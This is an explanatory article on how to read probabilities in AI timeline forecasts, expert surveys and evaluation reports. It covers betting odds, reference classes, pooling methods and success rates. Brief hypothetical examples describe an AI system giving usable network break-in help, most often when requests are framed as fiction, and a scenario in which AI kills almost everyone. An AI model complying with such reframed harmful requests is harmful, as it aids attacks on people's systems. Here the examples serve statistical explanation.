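# The meaning of reported probabilities in AI forecasts and evaluation reports

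## What a stated probability can mean

A stated probability is a number from 0 to 1, or a percentage, that someone attaches to an event or a claim. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters publish the chance that a system will reach a milestone by a given year, testers publish the share of tests in which a system did something dangerous, and developers estimate how likely a new system is to cause serious harm. These numbers can refer to quite different things. Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about what a probability refers to long before AI existed.

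Consider the sentence "there is a 10% chance" in four invented settings.

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect probabilities for future events. When a forecaster enters 10% for whether an AI system will win a certain mathematics prize by the end of 2027, she is reporting how confident she is that it will. Another forecaster can enter 40% for the same question without either of them having made an arithmetic mistake.

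A researcher runs a simulation of AI progress 10,000 times, varying the assumptions about money, chips and the speed of research. A prize-winning system appears before the end of 2027 in 1,000 of the runs. Here "10%" is the share of runs in which such a system appears. The researcher may still think the probability is higher because the simulation leaves out something important.

An evaluation log records what an AI system did in each attempt at a test. Suppose testers asked a system 200 times for help breaking into a computer network, and it gave usable help 20 times. This 10% is the observed frequency in those 200 attempts, with those prompts and settings.

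Finally, a developer's risk report gives a 10% chance that somebody will use a new system for a serious cyberattack within a year of its release. The release will happen only once, so the 10% cannot come from counting how often an attack followed it. The developer may have started from the log, a simulation or a poll of its staff, and a reader cannot tell which from the number.

### Frequency and propensity

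All four numbers can follow the same mathematical rules. In the standard version, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, no probability is below 0, the probability of something certain is 1, and the probabilities of two events that cannot both happen add up to the probability that one or the other happens. These rules can be used to calculate some probabilities from others, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, they do not supply the starting probabilities. Suitably rescaled lengths and masses also satisfy the rules. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, recommends treating each account of probability as having its own subject matter, which is also a sensible way to read the AI literature.

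A frequency is the share of cases in a stated set, called the reference class, in which something happens. The simplest frequency theory holds that a probability is just such a share. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn wrote of the proportion of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

The evaluation log fits this reading best. Its reference class is the 200 attempts, and anyone who has the log can recount them. Taking the 10% to mean more than that count raises problems. A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten, so a frequency can mislead people about the coin. On the simplest frequency theory, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its shape. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the frequency towards which an infinite series of trials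 would settle, accepted that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. By that standard, the forecaster's 10% and the risk report's 10% have no meaning either. But the standard is very strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that every real series of trials seems to be finite, so von Mises's theory would make all probability statements about the actual world meaningless.

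A propensity is a physical tendency of an arrangement to produce a certain result. Karl Popper developed the idea in the 1950s to make sense of statements in quantum physics about single events, such as the statement that a particular radium atom has a 1/2 probability of decaying within 1,600 years. In his early version, the tendency belongs to a repeatable experiment and appears in long-run frequencies. Other philosophers, including Ronald Giere, attribute it to the single occasion.

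AI systems that produce text usually pick each next word partly at random. Running one system repeatedly with the same prompt and settings therefore comes close to Popper's repeatable experiment, and a tester who writes that a system "has a 10% chance" of complying with a request may well mean a propensity. The test log is then evidence about that propensity, and the true figure could be 8% or 13%. For a forecast of a prize-winning AI system by the end of 2027, it is much harder to say what arrangement has the propensity.

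Donald Gillies objected that nobody can test a claim about a single-case propensity. Humphreys pointed out in 1985 that a sick patient may have a propensity to test positive for an illness, but it makes no sense to say that a positive result has a propensity to have come from a sick patient. Safety testers often want to reason backward from a bad test result to what the system is like, and for that they need another kind of probability.

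### The output of a model

"Model" in this reading means a set of equations or a program that represents part of the world, not an AI system. The simulation's 10% means that the event has a probability of 10% if the world works as the program does and the inputs vary as the researcher assumed. The runs are imagined histories, so the share of them in which the event happens is not an observed frequency. Using a million runs instead of 10,000 would make the percentage more stable but would not correct for a factor missing from the program.

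The choice of inputs matters even when the researcher tries to assume as little as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Someone who treats every side length as equally likely will put the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot at 1/2. But a side of at most half a foot means a face area of at most 1/4 of a square foot, so someone who treats every area as equally likely will answer 1/4. Equal weights on volume give 1/8. A modeller who knows nothing about the pace of AI progress faces the same choice, because equal weights on growth rates and equal weights on doubling times lead to different forecasts.

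A researcher with a simulation therefore still has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose the simulation gives the event a 10% chance. She is 70% confident that the simulation is roughly right, and thinks the chance is 30% if it is not. Her final figure is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%. This is an all-things-considered forecast, meaning her own degree of belief after adjusting the simulation's output for what it leaves out. A paper can report the 10%, the 16% or both.

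Some speakers combine their forecast with an allowance for the unknown in a way that listeners could not guess. The forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?* gives a "p(doom)", meaning a probability of catastrophe from AI, of 50%. Every scenario the writer can imagine ends badly, and the other 50% is an allowance for things not yet considered.

### Credence and betting odds

The forecaster's 10% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey, an English philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently found a way to measure degrees of belief through betting. On their account, a person's credence in an event is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

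A forecaster with a credence of 10% in an event would pay or accept $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A buyer at that price risks $10 to gain $90, so the forecaster regards odds of 9 to 1 against the event as fair. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* explains catastrophe estimates the same way. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 20% chance might bet at odds of 4 to 1 against it, without claiming to have counted past cases or to have a formal model behind the figure.

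Betting prices also show why credences should follow the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 60% that an AI system will win the prize by the end of 2027, and also a credence of 60% that none will. She will then pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if a system wins, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if none does. Only one ticket can pay out, so she loses $20 either way.

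| | A system wins | No system wins |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both tickets | −$120 | −$120 |
| Payment on the "wins" ticket | +$100 | $0 |
| Payment on the "does not win" ticket | $0 | +$100 |
| Result | −$20 | −$20 |

Credences of 40% and 40% also guarantee a loss. The other party would buy both tickets from her for $80 in total, and she would have to pay out $100. She avoids a sure loss only if the two credences add up to 100%. The general theorem is that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to some Dutch book. John Kemeny showed in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey those rules. Philosophers call credences that obey the rules coherent.

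Coherence is a weak requirement. A person who is 99% sure of something absurd meets it as long as she gives a 1% probability to its being false, and a single published percentage cannot violate it. Calibration is separate and concerns how well someone's probabilities match what happens over many forecasts.

Betting is also an imperfect measure of belief. People may refuse to bet, or may buy the ticket only at $5 and sell it only at $15, which suggests that their credence is a range rather than a point. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, notes that betting rates can in principle depend on what extra money is worth to the bettor if the event happens, as well as on belief. This is a serious problem when the event is a catastrophe. Around the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Even if he had been certain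 that it would, the bet would have been worth nothing to him. A common repair is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not she would trade at it. Ramsey himself moved away from psychology in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript from 1929, which treats credence as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes.

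De Finetti took a more radical view. He wrote in a 1974 preface that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", by which he meant that it does not exist outside people's opinions (Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces the preface with comments). According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti also rejected the idea that credences are guesses about objective probabilities. On this view, the forecaster's 10% cannot underestimate a true probability of 14%, because there is no true probability.

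Other philosophers accept both credences and physical chances, and connect the two. According to David Lewis's Principal Principle, if a rational person knows that the chance of an event is 10% and has no information that overrides this, her credence should be 10%. Similar principles for frequencies explain how a test result can properly be used as a forecast, and when it cannot. If the forecaster expects real users to word their requests differently from the testers, the log's 10% is only a starting point for her credence.

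### The reference class problem

Anyone who bases a credence on a frequency has to choose what to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of its author's chance of living to the age of 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. The share of people who reach 80 presumably differs between these groups, so he has one probability as a man, another as a non-smoker and a third as a non-smoking man. Frequencies alone do not determine which of these is his probability. He could narrow the class until he is its only member, but then the frequency can only be 0 or 1, which is known as the problem of the single case.

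Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, objects to the idea that the right reference class is the one that takes in all the relevant evidence. He argues that it is unclear which evidence is relevant to his lifespan without appealing to probabilities, which the class is supposed to provide.

The same problem could affect the 200 attempts in the evaluation log. Suppose that 40 of the prompts presented the break-in as part of a novel, and that all 20 cases of usable help came from those. The rate is then 10% over the whole log, 50% for the fiction prompts and 0% for the rest. Which figure applies to the public depends on how many users will present their requests as fiction. Unprecedented events can be classified in even more ways. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom) figures, says that a forecaster could class extinction through AI as a new technology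 going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence, and that each description suggests a different number.

### Randomness and ignorance

A person can be unsure of an outcome because the process behind it is random, or because she lacks information about something already fixed. Statisticians often call the first kind of uncertainty "aleatory" and the second "epistemic".

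A person has two coins. She knows that one is fair, while the other could have any bias, with every bias equally plausible to her. Her credence in heads on the next toss should be 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, her credence should stay at 50% for the fair coin. For the other, she can use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, by which the probability of another success after *N* successes in a row is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). That gives 11/12, or about 92%.

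In a safety assessment, a 10% probability of a dangerous answer on a single attempt can describe very different risks over many attempts. Suppose an AI system gives dangerous help at random in one attempt out of ten. The probability of at least one dangerous answer in a hundred independent attempts is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. Suppose instead that the system gives dangerous help either every time, because of a flaw, or never, and that the testers are 10% confident it has the flaw. The probability of at least one dangerous answer in a hundred attempts is then still 10%. One test would show whether the flaw exists, but no amount of testing would let the testers predict which of the random attempts will produce a dangerous answer.

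De Finetti considered the source of uncertainty irrelevant to a person's opinion. He argued that someone guessing the entries in a table of digits is in the same position whether the digits are random or are the 2001st to the 3000th decimals of π, so long as she has not looked them up. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys seems to have disagreed. He wrote that nobody knew the 10,000th digit of *e*, but that this did not make the probability that it is a 5 equal to 0.1, because mathematics already determines the digit. Bayesian Spectacles sides with de Finetti and asks why physics would not then determine the result of a coin toss. The two coins do not refute de Finetti either. They differ in how probable the person would consider heads on the eleventh toss after ten heads, which is a further credence that a single reported percentage leaves out.

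### The parts of a full probability statement

To know what "10%" means in a particular document, a reader needs six pieces of information.

1. The event, in words definite enough for people to agree afterwards whether it happened. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that some speakers include dystopian futures in "doom" while others mean only human extinction.
2. The time window. A risk of 10% a year, if the years are independent, comes to about 65% over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰).
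3. The conditions. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. If a cyberattack has a probability of 10% given that a developer releases a system, and the release has a probability of 50%, the probability of a release followed by an attack is 5%.
4. Whose judgement it is: one person's, the median of a panel or the official position of an organisation. Even a count involves judgement, because somebody decided what to score as usable help.
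5. The information behind it, including the date. A credence from before a round of tests and a credence from after it can differ without any change of mind about how to weigh evidence.
6. The reading: frequency, propensity, output of a model or credence.

With all six parts, the sentence in the risk report might read: "On 1 October 2026, after reading the test results and two outside reviews, the seven members of our risk team had a median credence of 10% that someone will use this system in a cyberattack that causes more than $100 million of damage within twelve months of its release, provided that we release it with the planned safeguards." The evaluation log contains no forecast, but it has to include the number of attempts, the prompts and settings, the date and the scoring rule.

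## What a forecast of an AI milestone reports

Forecasts of AI progress usually reach the public as a year, as in "AGI by 2050". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means an AI system that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Most forecasters spread their probability over many years, and somebody then reduces the spread to one date. That date depends on the event the forecaster had in mind, what she assumed about the rest of the world, how a survey team worded the question, and which point of her distribution she or a journalist reported. If the date comes from a panel, it also depends on how the team combined the answers.

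### The event

Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus make separate predictions of when "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" will arrive. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, score well on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam and learn an old video game. The requirements for the "first general AI system" are harder and include assembling a model car. Forecasters should therefore expect the second milestone later than the first, but a newspaper could report either date as the forecast for "general AI".

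Forecasts can use the same name for different events. An older questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the same term for AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that works as well as an average accountant, teacher and engineer could meet the older definition but be far from meeting the newer one.

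AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the researchers' answers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 at 50%. AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The answers put the chance of that at 50% by 2098.

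These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents put it 56 years later. Both definitions concern what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey consider the size of the gap unexplained and think that the different definitions and question formats may account for part of it.

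The 2023 survey had an even wider gap, 2047 against 2116, but its two questions differed in more than the definition. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed a series of questions about particular jobs, and thinking about jobs one at a time may remind respondents of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. The choice of question still affects the forecast more than developments in AI between the surveys did. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, from 2061 to 2042, which is about a third of the gap between the two milestones.

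Some forecasts concern whether people will agree that a milestone has been reached. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. In April and May 2026 the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the article describes the AGI question differently, as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work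 tasks".

The institute asks about agreement because it can count votes, whereas people may still dispute in 2050 whether AGI exists. But readers, and even the researchers, can confuse an event with a vote about it. The original text of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper on the first three rounds, gave the average expert's probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030 as 23%. The survey had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario as the best match. After readers objected, the institute changed the sentence to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose it.

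The correction considerably changes what the forecast means. Suppose an expert has a credence of 20% in rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to say progress was rapid if it was, and 10% to say so if it wasn't. She should then expect 26% of the votes to be for rapid progress (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). Another expert who trusts the panel less could give the same 26% with a quite different credence in rapid progress.

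Milestones based on a benchmark are easier to settle but narrower. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% probability that by 2030 a model will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster's date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The experts' date is twenty years earlier than the same panel's date for AGI because the two milestones differ, not because the experts changed their view of the pace of progress.

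### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

A survey team can name a year and ask how likely a milestone is to be reached by then, or name a probability and ask for the year by which the milestone is that likely to be reached. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings.

If respondents were perfectly consistent, it would not matter whether a survey asked them for a year or a probability. Suppose the median answer to "by what year is it 50% likely?" is 2050. Half of the respondents then named 2050 or an earlier year, so they must put the probability by 2050 at 50% or more, and everyone else must put it lower. The median answer to "how likely is it by 2050?" would therefore be 50%. So when the two framings give different results in similar groups, the wording has affected the answers.

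Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both framings in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. They asked when there will be an AI system with subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel. The AI researchers' median answers were as follows.

| The survey fixed | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 1% in 2024 | 25% by 2034 | 70% by 2100 |
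| The probability | 10% by 2030 | 50% by 2050 | 90% by 2100 |

The answers for 2100 in the two rows differ by 20 percentage points. One likely cause is that respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never". Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will never have subjective experience cannot name a year by which the probability reaches 90%, because it never rises above 80%. Many respondents thought "never" was possible. When asked about it separately, the AI researchers gave it a median probability of 10% and a mean of 29%.

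Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the framings in the curves' 50% dates. The effect of wording in this survey therefore shows mainly in the late part of the distribution, where the missing "never" option matters most. In AI Impacts' surveys, the fixed-years framing has tended to produce later dates for the middle of the distribution too.

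The curve fitting adds a step between a respondent's answers and the survey's reported result. Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 35% within 40. She has not said when it becomes 50% likely, so that date depends on the curve the analyst fits. A straight line through her last two answers reaches 50% after 55 years. If the analyst instead assumes the same chance of arrival every year and matches only her last answer, the probability reaches 50% after about 64 years.

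### Conditions

The instruction to assume undisrupted science makes a survey answer a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if science continues without disruption. A researcher who expects a war to interrupt chip production should leave that expectation out of her answer. A reader who wants to know when the milestone will arrive therefore needs to account for the chance of such disruptions.

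Forecasters often state conditions in passing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi wrote in November 2026 that he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 if "we do nothing to slow down". If governments or companies pause development in 2027, the absence of such automation by the end of 2028 would not count against his forecast.

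In LEAP, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median year for that agreement, if it happens at all, was 2050. The summary "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% probability that the panel does not agree before 2100. The unconditional probability of agreement by a given year is the conditional probability multiplied by 80%.

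| By | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability by 2050 is about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which happens in about 2057 if the conditional probability rises linearly between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a conditional median year of 2047, so their overall probability is about 40% by 2047.

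These products are approximate because each is the median of one set of answers multiplied by the median of another. A hypothetical example with three experts shows how such a product can be wrong.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert C | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

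For each expert, the numbers in the first two columns multiply to the number in the last. The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 28.5%. These can differ because the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. Other sets of answers would put the median of the last column above 40%. The exact figure requires multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

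### Mode, median and model output

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publish their probability distributions in unusual detail. One of their milestones is "TED-AI", an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they treat as their definition of AGI. In January 2026, the most likely year (the mode) in Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% probability that it would exist by then. His median, the date by which he considered it 50% likely to exist, was December 2030. He gave a 10% probability that it would arrive by 2027 and a 10% probability that it would arrive well after 2050.

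The mode comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of later years. The milestone cannot arrive earlier than today, but it can be delayed by any length of time. Each late year is improbable, but their combined probability is large. A forecaster with this sort of distribution can truthfully say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that the milestone probably won't happen by 2028.

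AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the date a simulation produces when the researcher sets every input to its median value from the median date across thousands of runs in which the inputs vary. The two dates can differ. Suppose a milestone needs both better chips and better algorithms, each is 50% likely to be ready by 2030, and the two are independent. With both inputs at their medians, the simulation reaches the milestone in 2030. When the inputs vary, both are ready by 2030 in only a quarter of the runs, so the median date is later.

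The other number is the all-things-considered forecast, which Lifland makes by adjusting the model's output. In January 2026, his median for a system that fully automates coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model made progress after full coding automation too slow. The model did not include AI systems speeding up hardware research or automating the wider economy.

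A forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive cannot give a mean date for its arrival. To calculate a mean, she multiplies each possible year by its probability and adds up the results. If she gives "never" a 20% probability, she has no year to multiply by 20%. Treating "never" as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite, however early the other 80% falls. She could report a mean conditional on AGI arriving, but that mean would become earlier if she moved probability from late years to "never".

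A forecast has a median date if it gives the event at least a 50% chance of ever happening, so the experts' 80% is enough. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date and can only report the probability that it arrives by a given year.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and rapidly improve themselves. About a year later they become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. The title made the story look like a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027.

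Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft early in 2024, but it had slipped to 2028 by publication. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for AGI at the time was 2031. The simulations he was looking at put a "superhuman coder" in 2027 or 2028, but he set his own median for that milestone at 2030 because he thought the models might be missing something, then added a year for AGI.

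In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that almost everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. He said they had tried to write down what they thought was most likely on the main points, though for the timing "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new simulation that the group released in December 2025. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The accompanying website displayed the dates produced by Lifland's median inputs. 一色 (2026) reported these dates for a Japanese technology site, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article's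 headline asks whether AGI will come in 2031, so it treats the date for an automated coder as a date for AGI.

Several newspapers interpreted the new dates as a delay from 2027. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The Guardian used nearly the same headline.

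In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. It said that some of the articles implied the group had been confident of 2027. It also said that most compared an old mode (the most likely date) with the new model's output at median inputs, and that the Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. It also objected that the articles presented the website's default dates as Kokotajlo's view when the inputs were Lifland's.

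| Date | What it is | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Modal year, April 2025 | Kokotajlo |
| 2028 | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Kokotajlo |
| 2031 | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Lifland |
| July 2034 | Model output for superintelligence, December 2025 | Lifland's inputs |
| December 2030 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Kokotajlo |
| January 2035 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Lifland |

The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved later. In nine months, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved two to three years later and Lifland's about four. Comparing 2027 with the website's dates exaggerated the change for Kokotajlo and wrongly implied that he had been certain about 2027. The group called this comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the mistake easy. It has since added a paragraph about uncertainty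 to the foreword of *AI 2027* and changed the website to show dates from Kokotajlo's inputs.

The group's own history of its medians also requires care. It puts Kokotajlo's 2018 median at 2070, but he had only given a 30% probability by 2040, and Lifland extrapolated the median from that. The entry for November 2020 comes from a remark about when a "point of no return" would happen. The one for November 2023 is his estimate of when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. A graph of these dates therefore reflects changes in the question as well as changes of opinion.

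The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026, first in Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and then slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By the August post's definition, an automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November the group published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title alone doesn't show whether 2027 is now a mode or a median. thezvi evidently read it as a probability above one half, since he disagreed by putting the full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

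### Pooling several forecasters

When several people forecast the same event, the combined probability depends on the method used to combine their answers. If five forecasts are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.3%. A third method converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event does not happen, then takes the geometric mean of the odds (here, the fifth root of their product). Converted back to a probability, the result is 2.0%. All three are legitimate summaries, though the mean is about ten times the median.

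An advantage of the median is that one person's exaggeration has little effect on it. If the person at 40% had said 99%, because she misread the question or wanted attention, the median would still be 1%. But it would also still be 1% if she had learned something that justified 99%. Medians can be incoherent too. Suppose three forecasters divide their credence among AGI before 2035, AGI from 2035 to 2050, and anything else. The first gives 60%, 30% and 10%; the second gives 10%, 60% and 30%; and the third gives 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the medians add up to 90% instead of 100%.

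Means always add up to 100% across the possible outcomes. There is also a simple argument for using them, which treats the forecasts as rival accounts of the world. If one of the five forecasters is right and nobody knows which, then each should get a weight of one fifth, and the resulting probability is 10.3%. The drawback is that the highest forecast dominates. The person at 40% contributes 8 of the 10.3 percentage points, so the mean would still be 8% if the other four had all said 0%.

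The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Going from 1% to 0.1% divides the odds by about ten, which affects the mean as much as any other tenfold change in the odds. The method uses odds because geometric means of plain probabilities can be inconsistent. The geometric mean of the five probabilities that the event will happen is 1.8%, and that of the five probabilities that it will not happen is 88.1%, so the two do not add up to 100%.

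This pooling method also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all five forecasters learn something that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, each should multiply their odds by ten. An analyst gets the same result by pooling the five revised forecasts or by multiplying the old pooled odds by ten.

| Method | Before the evidence | Revise, then pool | Pool, then revise |
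|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.3% | 30.9% | 53.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

With the mean, changing the order of the steps changes the answer from 31% to 54%. Statisticians who want a pooled forecast to behave like one person's credence count this as a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds. But if a single forecaster answers 0%, that method gives 0%, whatever the others believe. The choice of method depends on what the analyst thinks is causing the disagreement. The median is better if some answers are careless, and the mean is better if forecasters hold rival theories of which only one can be right. The geometric mean makes most sense when the forecasters are all competent and have weighed much the same evidence differently.

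Some forecasters also publish a figure that gives little weight to other people's opinions, so that pooling forecasts does not count a shared view several times. This figure is a poorer guide to what the forecaster would bet than an all-things-considered forecast.

Forecasts of dates involve the same choices. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to each person's three points and then aggregate the distributions. Both steps require judgement, so two analysts can get different dates from the same answers.

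Averaging the years themselves is rarely a good idea. In the survey on subjective experience, the AI researchers' median year for a 50% probability was 2050, but their mean was 2101 because a few people named very distant years. The public's median was also 2050, and its mean was 2179.

A pooled distribution also mixes each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. A thirty-year range could come from experts who are all unsure, or from confident experts who contradict each other. Publishing only the median of the experts' median forecasts leaves out both the uncertainty and the disagreement.

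Finally, the pooled figure depends on who answered. For its fourth survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis used 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, a more representative sample would give a date earlier than 2042.

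A group's forecast can move when its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind, which is why *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this by comparing the first-round and eighth-round answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both. They had predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", like electricity. In the nine months between the rounds, the experts' mean expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, while the share of them who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

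## What the percentages in AI evaluations measure

An evaluation is a scored test, or set of tests, of an AI system. When testers report that a system succeeded 60% of the time, this success rate is the share of scored attempts or tasks in which the system did what they were testing for. The meaning of this frequency depends on what the testers counted.

A percentage in an AI evaluation may come from running a single task many times, running many tasks once each, or putting one request in many different wordings. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company network, and the model completed it six times. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench,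 which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. The two figures are almost equal, but AISI's 60% is about one network and is a guide to other networks only if they are about as hard to attack. Irregular's 59% is an average, so the model could have a 59% chance at every part of the test, or it could be certain to succeed at some parts and have no chance at others.

### Half the tasks, or every task half the time

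Suppose two models attempt each of 100 tasks ten times. Model A has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Model B always solves 50 of the tasks and never solves the other 50. Both score 50%, but they differ greatly in how many tasks they solve at least once and how many they solve every time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 99.9% | 50% |
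| Tasks solved in all ten attempts | 0.1% | 50% |

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, it solves the task at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and in all *k* attempts with probability *p*^*k*. Model A is useful to anyone who can easily check the answers and try again. Model B suits someone who needs the same job done reliably every day, if that job is one of the 50 tasks it can solve.

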